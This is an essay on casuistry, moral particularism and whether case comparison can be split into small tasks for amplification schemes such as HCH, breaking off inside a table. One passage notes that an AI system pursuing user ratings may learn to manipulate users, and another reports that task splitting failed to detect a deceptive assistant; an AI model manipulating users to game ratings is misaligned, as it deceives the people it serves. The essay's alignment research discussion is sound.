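# Casuistry and paradigm-case analogy: can moral reasoning from cases be broken into small tasks?

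## What are casuistry, amplification and the particularist objection?

Casuistry is moral reasoning that settles a new case by comparing it with cases whose verdicts people already agree on. The casuist asks which of those cases the new one resembles in the ways that matter. Catholic theologians practised the method for centuries, until Blaise Pascal attacked it in the 1650s and left the word with its everyday meaning of clever excuse-making. In 1988 the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published *The Abuse of Casuistry*, a history of the method in which they also argued for reviving it, above all in medicine.

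Two other lines of work bear on whether the method can do what its defenders hope. Some AI safety researchers want to answer hard questions, including moral ones, by splitting them into small questions for many people or models, none of whom sees the whole. They call this amplification. Some moral philosophers, called particularists, argue that how a feature of a case counts morally depends on the rest of the case, which makes it doubtful that anyone can judge the pieces separately.

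### Judging by principle and judging by cases

Suppose a friend is in hospital, weak after a heart operation, and asks her visitor how her dog is. The dog died yesterday. The visitor could deduce what to say from a principle. If lying is always wrong, and "he's fine" would be a lie, then the visitor must not say it. A visitor who believes one should always do whatever causes the least suffering may deduce the opposite answer. Each conclusion depends entirely on its principle, so it loses its support if the principle turns out to have an exception. Two visitors who start from different principles also have little to discuss except which principle is true.

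A casuist starts from paradigm cases, whose verdicts few people would dispute, and compares other cases with them. For example, a doctor does wrong by falsely telling a patient that a tumour is harmless when the patient has asked outright and has a treatment to choose. A passer-by who sits with an injured driver does nothing wrong by keeping quiet about his passenger's death until the ambulance comes. The friend is like the patient in having asked outright. But she is closer to the driver in other ways, because nothing she has to decide this week depends on the answer, the news can wait, and the shock could hurt her now. However, the passer-by only kept quiet, whereas "he's fine" is a false statement. A casuist might well conclude that the visitor may steer the talk elsewhere for a few days but may not say that the dog is healthy. The comparison needs relevant similarities, meaning likenesses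 that bear on whether two cases deserve the same verdict, so it doesn't matter that the friend and the patient are both in hospital beds.

*Casuistry* (Tallmon, 2001) quotes Jonsen and Toulmin's definition of the method as "procedures of reasoning based on paradigms and analogies" that lead to an expert opinion about particular obligations. Casuists frame that opinion in maxims, short general moral sayings such as "do no harm", which hold with certainty only in typical conditions. Casuistry has no single top principle from which the rest follows. Jonsen and Toulmin compared deductive argument to a chain and casuistry to a rope, whose strength comes from many strands lying side by side.

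Jonsen and Toulmin's confidence in cases came partly from working with a national commission, set up by the US Congress, on the ethics of research with human subjects. Its eleven members usually agreed on what to recommend, even in detail, but, as the National Academies recount from Toulmin's report, they did not agree on the principles behind the recommendations. *Principles, First or Last?*, Gaffney's 1990 review of the book, objects that Jonsen and Toulmin plainly thought the commissioners' shared verdicts correct but gave readers no reason to think so, or even a sense of what "correct" would mean. Gaffney also points out that in the traditional definition of casuistry they cite, the casuist applies general rules to particular cases, whereas the commission started with cases and came to principles afterwards. The objection about correctness is fair, since eleven people can share a mistake.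 But the commission's experience does suggest that people who cannot agree on a moral theory may still have settled cases in common to reason from.

Comparison is harder when a new case resembles two settled cases that support different verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives the example of surrogate motherhood. A surrogacy contract could be compared to an agreement with a babysitter, which is clearly acceptable, or to one with a prostitute, which is not clearly so. The better comparison depends on whether the care of a child or the payment for intimate use of a body is the more relevant feature. According to the entry, despite casuistry's long history, there is little useful to say about how one ought to reason when analogies compete.

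### Splitting a question among many workers

*Factored Cognition*, a project of Ought, a research organisation that studied ways of dividing up thought, introduces amplification with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes but runs so fast that you get its answer at once. You could answer many more questions this way than you could alone. Each copy then gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. After three rounds the arrangement holds 1,010,101 people and about 250,000 hours of thought, though nobody has thought for longer than fifteen minutes.

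In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the same idea with no limit on the number of levels. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as a tree, with the original question at the top, subquestions on the branches, and at the tips questions small enough for a person to answer unaided. Each person in the tree has little time and sees only a short question and a few answers from the people below.

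Choosing between two apartments shows how workers might divide a question. For each apartment, one worker reads the lease, another times the walk to the station, and a third looks for signs of damp. The person at the top compares the two sets of answers, so nobody has to hold everything in mind. The scheme assumes that hard questions in general can be divided like this into parts that workers can answer with little or no view of the rest, and that somebody can combine the answers under the same limits.

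Christiano offered HCH as a precise model of a person's enlightened judgement, roughly what that person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for. He called the model problematic but kept it because there were few others. He did not know whether a real system built this way would keep reflecting the person's judgement while making full use of the underlying AI's abilities.

Amplification is attractive for moral questions because nobody has to state the goal separately. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from tasks such as economic policy, where no single person can tell whether an AI system's work is good. The usual remedy is to train the system on something measurable, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that pursues such a measure hard enough may learn to manipulate users into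 giving high ratings. In amplification, the goal is implicit in how a human chooses subquestions and decides what to make of the answers. They note that this last step usually involves "both facts and value judgments". Supporters can therefore hope to reach a verdict that a person would accept on long reflection by combining judgements small enough for people to make well, without first settling which moral theory is correct.

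Their paper turned the picture into a training method. A human expert answers a question with the help of several copies of an AI model, and the model learns to predict the team's answers. At first the model is no help, so the expert in effect works alone. As the model learns the easy answers, the team can manage slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those too. In experiments on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, the method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues said plainly that the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

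That question is still open. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the proposed methods that researchers have not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subquestions covered what a conversation was about but missed whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Better subquestions might have prevented this, so the failure doesn't rule out the approach. But it shows that an evaluation can go wrong because of how the task is split, even if no worker makes a mistake. Moral questions could go wrong in the same way, since examining each word of a remark separately may not show whether the remark is cruel.

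### Why particularists distrust the pieces

Particularism is the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of moral principles. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, grants in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that some principles may exist, but considers them crutches that a morally sensitive person could do without. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's main book on the subject, *Ethics without Principles*, complains that writers keep confusing particularism with truisms, such as that details matter or that applying a rule takes judgement.

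Particularism gets its force from the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a feature which favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) retells one of Dancy's examples. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But Dancy holds that if you stole the book from the library, the fact that I borrowed it from you gives me no reason at all to return it to you, not even a small one that the library's claim outweighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) makes clear that holism is a claim about what is possible, so a holist can allow that some features in fact count the same way in every case.

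The rival picture is a list of pros and cons. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, illustrates it with Andy, who is choosing between two apartments. Andy lists the considerations for and against each, decides how much weight each consideration has, and judges which apartment they favor on balance. Berker separates three levels in the moral version of this picture: the plain facts, the reasons those facts give rise to, and the verdict the reasons support. Particularists accept these levels but deny that any finite rule leads from one to the next, and think instead that it is, in Berker's phrase, "judgment all the way down".

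Suppose a tree of workers is told to score each feature of the book case separately and add the scores. One worker reads "she borrowed the book from him" and gives three points to returning it to him. Another reads "the book belongs to the library" and gives two points to taking it there. By these scores, she should return the book to the thief. Both scores would be sensible in most cases, but on Dancy's account the first should have been zero, because of a fact that only the second worker had read. A higher score for the library would produce the right verdict here, but only by luck, since the first score would still be wrong. To correct it, a worker would have to consider the borrowing and the theft together and see how one affects the other, which no worker can do when the features are scored separately.

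The difficulty here does not depend on accepting particularism. The philosopher Shelly Kagan used the term "additive fallacy" for the related mistake of assuming that a factor that makes a certain difference between one pair of cases must make the same difference between every other pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that moral theorists need a theory of how factors interact, which Dancy would resist. Berker goes further against the particularists, arguing that if reasons vary as much as they say, the notion of a reason for action stops making sense. Even if he is right, a scheme that scores features one at a time still needs a way to identify which features change the force of which others.

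HCH, as Christiano described it, does not require adding up scores. A worker can ask whatever seems useful, and could send the theft and the borrowing down the tree together. But if almost any fact could alter the force of almost any other, a careful worker would have to pass on the whole case, and the questions would no longer be small. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that working on pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole, and they expect that a trained model may find holistic shortcuts of its own. The particularist's objection, however, is about correctness, and if the tree's answers are wrong, a model that learns to reach them faster will still give wrong answers.

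Reasoning from cases may offer a way around the particularist objection, because particularists don't object to consulting other cases. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy allows that a person may sometimes be able to see the right answer only by working towards it from other cases. He thinks that if a feature mattered in one case, it might well matter in another, which is a reason to check, but he denies that it must. Casuists may want more from a paradigm case, since they expect its settled verdict to carry some weight in the new case, and Dancy thinks good judges need no fixed stock of paradigms. Still, casuistry may suit a particularist because it needs no master principle. It may also suit amplification because it consists of comparisons, and it seems that a worker with fifteen minutes could compare two short cases. But it may not be able to suit both if judging that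 two cases are relevantly similar already requires a view of the whole, which no worker has.

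## How is a case decided in Jonsen and Toulmin's method?

The casuists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries published volumes of verdicts but wrote almost nothing about how they reached them, so Jonsen and Toulmin had to infer the method from what casuists did. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* they identified six regular practices: casuists grouped cases around paradigm cases, appealed to maxims, examined the circumstances, stated how sure they were, gathered several separate arguments and finished with a practical answer. Montgomery (1994), in *Through the Eyes of Paradigms*, objects that these practices do not amount to a clear procedure for use in a hospital. He reads Jonsen's 1991 article, "Casuistry as Methodology in Clinical Ethics", as an attempt to supply one.

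Jonsen organised that article around three terms from the natural sciences. Morphology is the study of how a single case is built, taxonomy places the case in a series with others, and kinetics is the study of how a verdict on one case shifts the verdicts on neighbouring cases. This is not yet a step-by-step procedure. Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, notes that the order of the steps varies between Jonsen's papers. In some, the casuist starts by looking for a paradigm case, and in others by identifying the topic that the case falls under. In a 1995 encyclopedia entry on casuistry, Jonsen wondered whether "methodology" was too formal a word for what casuists do.

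### Morphology: finding what the case turns on

In January 1988 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed a one-page story called "It's Over, Debbie", by a doctor whose name it withheld. The doctor, a gynaecology trainee on night duty, answers a call from a cancer ward where he or she does not normally work. Debbie is twenty and dying of ovarian cancer. She weighs eighty pounds, chemotherapy has failed, she has not eaten or slept for two days, and she is fighting for breath. An older woman is holding her hand. Debbie's only words to the doctor are "Let's get this over with." The doctor leaves and asks a nurse to draw up 20 milligrams of morphine, then comes back and tells the two women that it will let Debbie rest and that they should say goodbye. The doctor injects the morphine expecting it to stop Debbie's breathing, and within minutes it does.

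A casuist starts with the structure of the case. In the passages that Tallmon quotes, Jonsen describes a case as a set of circumstances around a centre made up of maxims. In a hard case, the maxims conflict. The casuist's first job is to find out which maxims the case involves and exactly where they conflict, which may not be obvious from the way someone tells the story.

To find the collision, the casuist works through a fixed list of headings, which Jonsen calls topics, a term from classical rhetoric. Jonsen, the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade proposed four for medicine: the medical facts and what treatment could achieve, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life, and the context, including cost and law. The University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools* presents them to clinicians as four boxes to fill in, much as a medical student takes a history and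 examines a patient. Each heading leads to further questions. A doctor who has asked what the patient wants, for instance, next asks whether she understands her situation and whether anybody is putting pressure on her.

In Debbie's case, the medical box contains a fatal illness and severe breathlessness. Doctors commonly relieve such breathlessness with smaller doses of morphine, but the story doesn't mention anyone trying that. The preferences box contains five words she said to the doctor. They might have been a plea for death, a plea for relief or a wish to be done with one more doctor, and the doctor did not ask which she meant. Her quality of life was terrible and had no prospect of improving. As for context, it was the middle of the night, the doctor had never met her and did not consult any of the physicians who had been treating her, and the law forbade killing a patient.

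Before the boxes are filled in, the maxims "relieve suffering" and "respect the patient's wishes" seem to favour the injection, while "doctors must not kill" forbids it. Once they are filled in, the first two maxims support it much less, because nobody had established what Debbie wished and a smaller dose might have relieved her suffering. The remaining question is whether a doctor may deliberately kill a dying patient to end her suffering when she has not clearly asked to die and nobody has tried milder means. Jonsen calls such a point, where the lines of questioning meet, the issue. Four people could have filled in the four boxes separately, but only someone who had read all four would have seen that the lack of evidence about Debbie's wishes in one box greatly weakened a maxim that the other boxes had left intact.

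Morphology also covers the standard forms that arguments take in cases of a given kind. Someone makes a claim, supports it with facts and relies on a maxim to connect the two. An opponent looks for a rebuttal, which is a circumstance in which the maxim would not hold. Toulmin had analysed everyday argument in this way decades earlier. In the doctor's defence, the claim is that the injection was right, the supporting fact is that Debbie was suffering, the maxim is that doctors should relieve suffering, and the rebuttal is that this holds only for permissible means. The same pattern fits any defence of mercy killing.

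### Taxonomy: placing the case in a line

The casuist next looks for settled cases to compare with the new one. Jonsen calls this step taxonomy, a label Tallmon traces to *taxis*, the Greek word for drawing up soldiers in a line of battle. A paradigm case comes first in the line. Jonsen defined it in 1991 as one where the circumstances are clear, the relevant maxim is unambiguous and the rebuttals are weak "in the minds of almost any observer". In his encyclopedia entry, his example of a line of homicide cases begins with a vicious, unprovoked attack on someone who has done no harm, where the prohibition on killing plainly applies. Further along, that same person kills an attacker in self-defence, and the prohibition allows an exception. Rubeis and Steger (2017), in *Casuistry and Clinical Decision Making*, also take the unprovoked killing of an innocent person as a possible paradigm for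 assisted dying.

A line of cases that includes Debbie's might therefore start with a robber who kills a stranger. The second case is a doctor who secretly kills a dying patient who has said she wants to live, and the third is Debbie's doctor. The fourth is a doctor who has cared for a patient for years, has failed to control her pain, and gives her a fatal dose after she has asked for it repeatedly and with a clear mind. The last is a doctor few people would call a killer, who gives a dying patient as much morphine as her breathlessness requires, knowing that it may shorten her life but not aiming at her death.

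Casuists compare neighbouring cases circumstance by circumstance. Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), gives an example from research ethics. The director of a reputable nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, and the patients cannot give informed consent. The paradigm of wrongful research is the Nazi doctors' experiments, which exposed prisoners to lethal cold. That case alone seems to show that researchers must always have the subject's consent. Arras then asks who, what, where and when. The subjects are patients, whereas the Nazis used members of enslaved populations. The researchers would watch and film people eating, in a regulated home, after the families and an ethics committee had agreed. Arras concludes that the study may be so far from the paradigm that it is acceptable without the patients' own consent. On this view, nobody can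 weigh consent against the benefits of research without knowing the details of the case.

The further a case is from the paradigm, the less sure the casuist can be. In his entry, Jonsen attaches "a high degree of assurance" to paradigm cases and varying degrees of probability to the rest. "Probable" here has the casuists' old meaning, "backed by solid reasoning and respected authors". It does not refer to the odds of being right, so two casuists could hold probable opinions on opposite sides. Jonsen gives no scale for distance, so he can say that one case is further from the paradigm than another, but not how far a case must be before the paradigm stops deciding it.

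His own example is a line of cases about life support. It begins with a patient who is brain-dead, since nobody has a duty to treat a corpse. Next come patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are alive but show no awareness, and then patients with diminished mental capacity. People agree about the first case and argue more and more about the others. Along the line, doctors owe the patient more treatment, but casuists become less certain how much. Certainty probably doesn't keep falling, though. If the line continued to a fully conscious patient who needs a ventilator for a week and wants it, hardly anyone would doubt that doctors should provide it. But that certainty comes from a second paradigm case at the other end of the line, with the opposite verdict.

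### Kinetics: how one verdict moves another

Jonsen compares the effect of a paradigm case to that of a moving billiard ball striking one at rest. A settled verdict creates a presumption about the next case. If killing is wrong in the paradigm case, the casuist presumes it is wrong in the next case too, unless the two cases differ in a way that could justify a different verdict (a distinction). Each distinction may weaken the presumption, and at some point in the line of cases it no longer holds.

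Three apparent differences might weaken the presumption against killing in the case of Debbie's doctor. Unlike the robber's victim, Debbie was dying, she was in agony and she may have asked for death. However, she may not have asked, and her agony would count for more if the doctor had first tried to relieve it in some other way. A casuist could therefore say with some confidence that this doctor acted wrongly. That verdict does not automatically apply to a doctor who acts on a patient's repeated and considered requests. The differences are much stronger in that case, so a careful casuist would give an opinion with less assurance or admit that respected people hold both views.

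In the summary of the 1991 article that Montgomery quotes, Jonsen also says that new and sometimes unprecedented circumstances may raise a marginal or exceptional case to the level of a paradigm. Later casuists can then reason from it. The stock of paradigm cases grows this way when medicine creates situations that no earlier casuist had to consider, such as a body that a ventilator keeps breathing after the brain has died.

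Debbie's case has moved in this way. According to Braunack-Mayer, Jonsen came to cite it as a paradigm for modern casuists, along with the cases of Karen Ann Quinlan, whose father won the right in 1976 to have her ventilator removed, and Baby Doe of Bloomington, a newborn with Down syndrome whose parents refused surgery he needed. He chose them because public argument over these cases had produced some consensus about the right thing to do. One reply to Debbie's story in the medical journal, by four doctors, was titled "Doctors Must Not Kill".

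Even so, Debbie's case is an awkward paradigm. Rubeis and Steger describe a paradigm as simple in structure, the moral issue in its purest form, but Debbie's doctor did several questionable things. He or she killed a patient, acted on an unclear request, skipped milder treatment and consulted nobody. People who agree that the doctor was wrong may object to different things, and their disagreement will stay hidden until they consider another case. In the next case in the series, someone who objects to the killing will condemn the doctor, while someone who objects only to the haste will not.

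No rule determines when the distinctions are strong enough to overcome the presumption. Jonsen leaves that to *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which he describes as an experienced and prudent person's perception that this is the best course in these circumstances. Tallmon thinks practical wisdom is also needed much earlier, to decide which circumstances are relevant. Some critics suspect that these judgments rest on an unstated principle. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that practical wisdom requires a view of the goods at stake, so people who disagree about those goods are unlikely to reach consensus by attending to cases. For example, someone who thinks each remaining day of life is precious and someone who cares mainly about a peaceful death could fill in Debbie's four boxes identically and still place her case at different points in the line.

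### Strong's method: a paradigm for each option

Carson Strong, an American clinical ethicist, proposed a version of casuistry that compares the new case with two or more paradigms. The casuist lists the options open to the person who must decide, then looks for a case in which each option is clearly right. After working out how cases of this kind differ in ways that matter, the casuist asks which paradigm the new case is closer to. (Rubeis and Steger label Strong's approach "single paradigm comparison", but Strong uses almost that description for Jonsen's.)

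Debbie's doctor could have given enough morphine to ease her breathing or enough to kill her. For the first option, a suitable paradigm is a dying patient whose breathlessness responds to drugs and who has never asked to die. The second is harder to match, but philosophers who write about euthanasia often imagine a lorry driver trapped in a burning cab, whom nobody can free and who begs a bystander to shoot him. Many people think the bystander may shoot. Like the driver, Debbie was suffering badly and was going to die, but other relief was available, there was time to talk to her, and her request was unclear. On these points she is closer to the patient in the first paradigm, whose doctor should only ease the breathlessness.

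Jonsen's and Strong's versions give the same verdict on Debbie's doctor, but the casuist answers a different question in each. In Jonsen's, one settled case sets a presumption, and the casuist must judge whether the new case is different enough to escape it. In Strong's, the casuist judges only which of two settled cases the new one is closer to. That seems easier for someone with little time. It also shows what would have had to be different for the injection to be right, while comparing the injection only with unprovoked killing leaves this vague. But Strong's casuist must find an agreed case for every option, and some options may have none; not everyone accepts the verdict on the lorry driver, for example.

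Strong also thinks his version is easier to defend. He holds that, of five standard objections to casuistry, one succeeds against Jonsen's approach and none succeeds against his own. The five include the complaint that casuists who start from different paradigms reach different conclusions. Using several paradigms together should reduce that risk, though two casuists could still pick different sets.

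### Do people reason this way?

Jonsen and Toulmin also claim that everyday moral reasoning already looks more like casuistry than like deduction from principles. If they are right, most people can already compare cases without special training. Their main evidence comes from the national commission on research with human subjects, where Jonsen was a commissioner and Toulmin was on the staff. The commission's members agreed on recommendations but not on the principles behind them.

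Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes Toulmin's recollection that, when the commissioners asked themselves what justified a recommendation, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones. Benjamin calls this an overlapping consensus, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement among people who start from different outlooks. But people can reach such a consensus without comparing cases, since each of the eleven commissioners might have deduced the recommendation from his or her own principles. Toulmin's account is therefore good evidence that a group can settle practical questions without shared principles, but much weaker evidence that the members reasoned from paradigms.

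The commissioners may also have had a practical reason to agree. Benjamin cites an argument by Morris Abram, who chaired a later presidential commission on medical ethics, and the lawyer Susan Wolf that such a body can only persuade, and persuades nobody unless its members are nearly unanimous. Some agreement in commissions may therefore be compromise, with members signing recommendations they would not have written alone.

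The commission's own Belmont Report of 1978 gives principles a larger part. It ties respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to weighing risks against benefits, and justice to the fair selection of subjects. According to the National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse*, the commission's recommendations rested on these principles. Both accounts may be true, because a group can agree on cases first and write down principles later, and three principles this broad leave room for Catholics and humanists to disagree about their basis. Still, the commission issued the report jointly, whereas the casuist account comes from two participants who went on to write a book defending casuistry. Braunack-Mayer similarly objects that Jonsen and Toulmin report what they saw the other commissioners doing but leave out what the others thought they were doing. She adds that the commissioners were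 a select group with expertise in fields such as medicine, law and theology, debating problems that most people never face.

Casuists also appeal to medicine, saying that doctors recognise a disease by comparing the patient with earlier ones. Rubeis and Steger compare this claim with psychological research on diagnosis and find it partly right. Doctors do match a patient to remembered cases when the symptoms are clear and typical. When the symptoms are ambiguous, as with a headache that could come from tense muscles or from migraine, they work more slowly, forming hypotheses and collecting data to test them. Choosing a treatment is a different task because doctors must weigh the benefits and risks of the alternatives. None of this research concerns moral judgement. But if moral judgement works similarly, people would compare cases most readily when the answer is fairly obvious, whereas casuists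 offer their method mainly for hard cases.

Braunack-Mayer looked for more direct evidence in 1993 by interviewing 15 general practitioners in South Australia about an ethical problem they had met at work. The interviews averaged a little over an hour. In the 13 with usable recordings, she counted 84 stories, between two and fourteen from each doctor, not including the opening account of the problem. Nearly all came from the doctors' own clinical experience. The doctors used 49 of the stories to illustrate a rule of thumb and 25 to make a point through the outcome. Sixteen included plain description of what the work is like.

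One rural doctor with more than thirty years in practice believed in being honest with patients but said he would never tell anyone how many months they had left. To explain why, he described a woman with slow-growing lung cancer. A hospital had told her she had only a few months to live and had not offered her another appointment. Two and a half years later she was still spending most of her time at home, though she was often frightened and had needed a lot of counselling. Like a casuist, he attached a maxim, to be honest with patients, to a particular case and used the case to find the maxim's limits.

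Yet the woman with lung cancer is not a paradigm in Jonsen's sense. His paradigms have been through years of public argument, whereas nearly all the doctors' stories were private, and they often lacked clear verdicts that other people shared. Eight of the 13 doctors said that they sometimes discussed problems with colleagues or sought their advice, and two said, with regret, that they never discussed ethics with colleagues. Braunack-Mayer concludes that casuistry plays a part in everyday moral reasoning, but a less prominent one than Jonsen and Toulmin suppose.

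Even that may be an overstatement. In 49 of the 84 stories, the doctor stated a rule and then told the story to illustrate it. These doctors could have been reasoning from the rule and adding the story to persuade the interviewer. The doctors were volunteers, recruited through a newsletter sent to about a thousand practitioners, and the questions about who was involved, where and when encouraged them to tell stories. The interviews show that these doctors readily used cases to explain themselves, but it is harder to tell from a conversation held afterwards whether they had also used those cases to decide what to do.

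## Which small tasks would the comparison of cases break into?

Jonsen's method, as set out for hospital use, already looks like a set of small tasks. In the University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology*, clinicians fill in the four boxes and then answer a list of short questions, from "What is this a case of?" to whether the differences between the case and a paradigm case are ethically significant. It seems that several people could answer one question each, instead of one clinician answering them all.

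Ought's factored cognition depends on such "small and mostly context-free contributions". Part of its appeal is that people can supervise the reasoning by inspecting each step as well as the final result. That would be especially useful for moral questions, where outcomes give little feedback. For example, no later event will prove that the hospital visitor was right to avoid the subject of the dead dog.

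Comparing cases also looks easier to divide into small tasks than applying a moral theory. Somebody has to choose a theory before workers can apply it, and nobody can settle that choice in fifteen minutes. When workers compare cases, they receive the verdict on each paradigm along with the question. For example, a worker comparing the visitor with the doctor who lied about a tumour can take it as agreed that the doctor did wrong, and doesn't have to explain why.

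Each comparison is also local. A worker comparing the visitor with the doctor needs only two short stories, whereas a worker estimating whether a lie does more good than harm may have to trace its effects on the friend, on her trust in the visitor and on anyone else who hears about it. A mistake in the comparison with the doctor also doesn't affect the comparison with the passer-by who kept quiet at the roadside.

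The workers also don't have to share principles, just as the members of the national commission didn't have to. Paulo (2019) observes in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* that reasoning from cases can bridge the gap between rival moral theories. Supporters of any theory can report that the patient with the tumour had a treatment to choose and that the friend in hospital doesn't.

But a theory can have a large advantage if it includes a rule for combining the workers' answers. In classical utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total happiness it produces, the rule is to add them up. Jonsen leaves that step to practical wisdom, so the argument for splitting up casuistry is much better for the early steps than for the last one.

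### Seven tasks

No published proposal seems to join casuistry to amplification. *Case Repositories* (2023), which comes fairly close, proposes collecting questions that people might ask an AI system, having experts name the dimensions that matter, generating variations with a language model and asking the public to judge them. The judged cases could then serve as precedents for the system's behaviour. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares such case-based methods with legal reasoning. Neither paper divides a single comparison among workers who each see only part of it, so the scheme below combines Jonsen's and Strong's methods with Ought's idea.

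A computer program has shown that the middle steps of such a scheme are workable. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth. In one dilemma from a pair, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction she needs. In the other, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, has discovered halfway through the season that his star player is three months too old.

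The program starts by matching reasons across the two cases. It pairs the client's right to know with the other teams' claim to a game played by the rules, because both concern fairness. It then adjusts the strength of each reason. Fairness is stronger in Victor's case because clients place special trust in their lawyers. Finally, the program selects the points worth mentioning and writes them up.

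Five professional ethicists scored twenty of these comparisons out of ten. The averages were 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two comparisons written by people averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, although they did not cover the same pairs of cases. That is a respectable result for 1995, but the program received each case already coded as a set of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons. It also gave reasons why Victor had the stronger grounds for telling the truth and reasons why Terry did, without concluding what either should do.

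A complete scheme would need at least seven tasks:

| Task | Input | Output | What the worker must know | How another worker could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the new case | Everything known about the situation | A short account of the facts | Which kinds of fact can matter morally | Read the original material and look for omissions |
| 2. Find candidate paradigms | The short account and a stock of settled cases | A few cases with their verdicts | What makes a case worth comparing | Search again, and confirm that people agree on each verdict |
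| 3. List shared features | The new case and one paradigm | Features present in both | How to read the two stories | Find the words in each story that support the answer |
| 4. List differences | The new case and one paradigm | Features present in only one | How to read the two stories | Find the words in one story and confirm their absence from the other |
| 5. Say which side each feature favours | One feature and the act in question | For the act, against it, or neither | Common maxims and their usual exceptions | Answer again without seeing the first answer |
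| 6. Say whether each difference matters | Both cases, the verdict on the paradigm and one difference | Yes or no, with a reason | Why people accept that verdict | Change the paradigm in that one respect and see whether the verdict changes |
| 7. Combine | All the answers so far | A verdict and a degree of confidence | How to weigh one comparison against another | Give the same answers to somebody else and compare verdicts |

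The fifth task is to assign each feature a polarity, meaning the verdict it favours, if any. A feature that favours one of the verdicts is called a factor. The friend asked outright about her dog, which counts against lying to her, but the shock could hurt her, which counts in favour. The colour of her blanket favours neither verdict, so it isn't a factor.

Once somebody has decided which side each factor favours, finding distinctions is almost clerical. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on legal reasoning, gives the models a step-by-step recipe. They look for factors that favoured the winning side in the earlier case and are missing from the new one, and for factors that favour the losing side and appear only in the new one. In the tumour case, the verdict went against the lie. The patient had a treatment to choose, which counted against lying, and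 the friend has no such choice, so this is a distinction. The danger that shock would harm the friend is another, because it favours the lie and the patient did not face it. A worker could find both by following the recipe, without judging whether they are enough to excuse the visitor.

Philosophers already use the check on the sixth task. Paulo discusses Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond, whom nearly everyone thinks a passer-by must save, and a starving child far away. Someone might object that many other people could help the starving child. Singer replies by imagining idle bystanders at the pond. If the passer-by must still save the drowning child, then the fact that others could help doesn't excuse anyone from helping. A worker could test the tumour case in the same way by supposing that the patient has no treatment to choose. Many people would still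 think the doctor wrong to lie. If they are right, the lack of a decision is not enough by itself to excuse the visitor.

Checking the final task is harder. Two people who give the same verdict may both be wrong, and if they disagree, comparing their verdicts doesn't show who made the mistake.

### Forty one-minute questions

Suppose the visitor is considering saying "he's fine", and the scheme compares her case with five settled cases. Two are the doctor's and the passer-by's. In the others, a seller tells a buyer that a crashed car has never been damaged, a neighbour misleads a murderer about where his next victim lives, and a husband denies planning anything for his wife's birthday to keep her party a surprise.

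The workers look for eight features. Does the speaker say something false? Did the listener ask outright? Does she have a decision that depends on the answer? Could the truth harm her now? Could she be told later instead? Does the speaker gain? Does the speaker have a professional duty to her? Will she be glad afterwards that the speaker misled her?

Five paradigms and eight features make 40 checks. In each check, a worker reads two short stories and says whether one feature is present in both, in one or in neither. A check should usually take no more than a minute, so one person could finish the set in about 40 minutes, or 40 people working at the same time could finish it in about a minute. If the workers record what they found in the paradigms, a later case needs only eight new checks.

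Even if each answer has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is only about 45%. Having three workers do every check and using the majority answer raises this to about 95% and takes two hours of work in total. That calculation assumes that the workers make mistakes independently, but an ambiguous sentence may well mislead all three.

The 40 checks cover only the third and fourth tasks. Somebody must choose the five paradigms and eight features beforehand and combine the results afterwards. Letting each worker list whatever features seem relevant would avoid a fixed checklist, but workers might list too many. In RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, models that had to list all the premises of an argument tended to list too many. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score from 0.510 to 0.662 out of 1, on a measure that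 rewards finding the right premises and penalises extra ones. Workers couldn't get the same help with a new moral case, because nobody knows in advance how many features they should list.

### Three conditions for a successful split

For the scheme to work, each worker must be able to answer from a short input, and the answer must not depend on the answers to other tasks, though a worker may start from a description that someone else has finished. Together, the answers must determine the verdict, so that two people given the same set could not reasonably reach different conclusions.

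The third condition concerns the whole set of answers and depends on how somebody combines them. The first six tasks do unevenly on the other two:

| Task | Short input | Independent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the new case | In doubt | In doubt |
| Find candidate paradigms | Plausible, one settled case at a time | In doubt |
| List shared features | Plausible | Plausible |
| List differences | Plausible | Plausible |
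| Say which side each feature favours | Plausible | In doubt |
| Say whether each difference matters | In doubt | In doubt |

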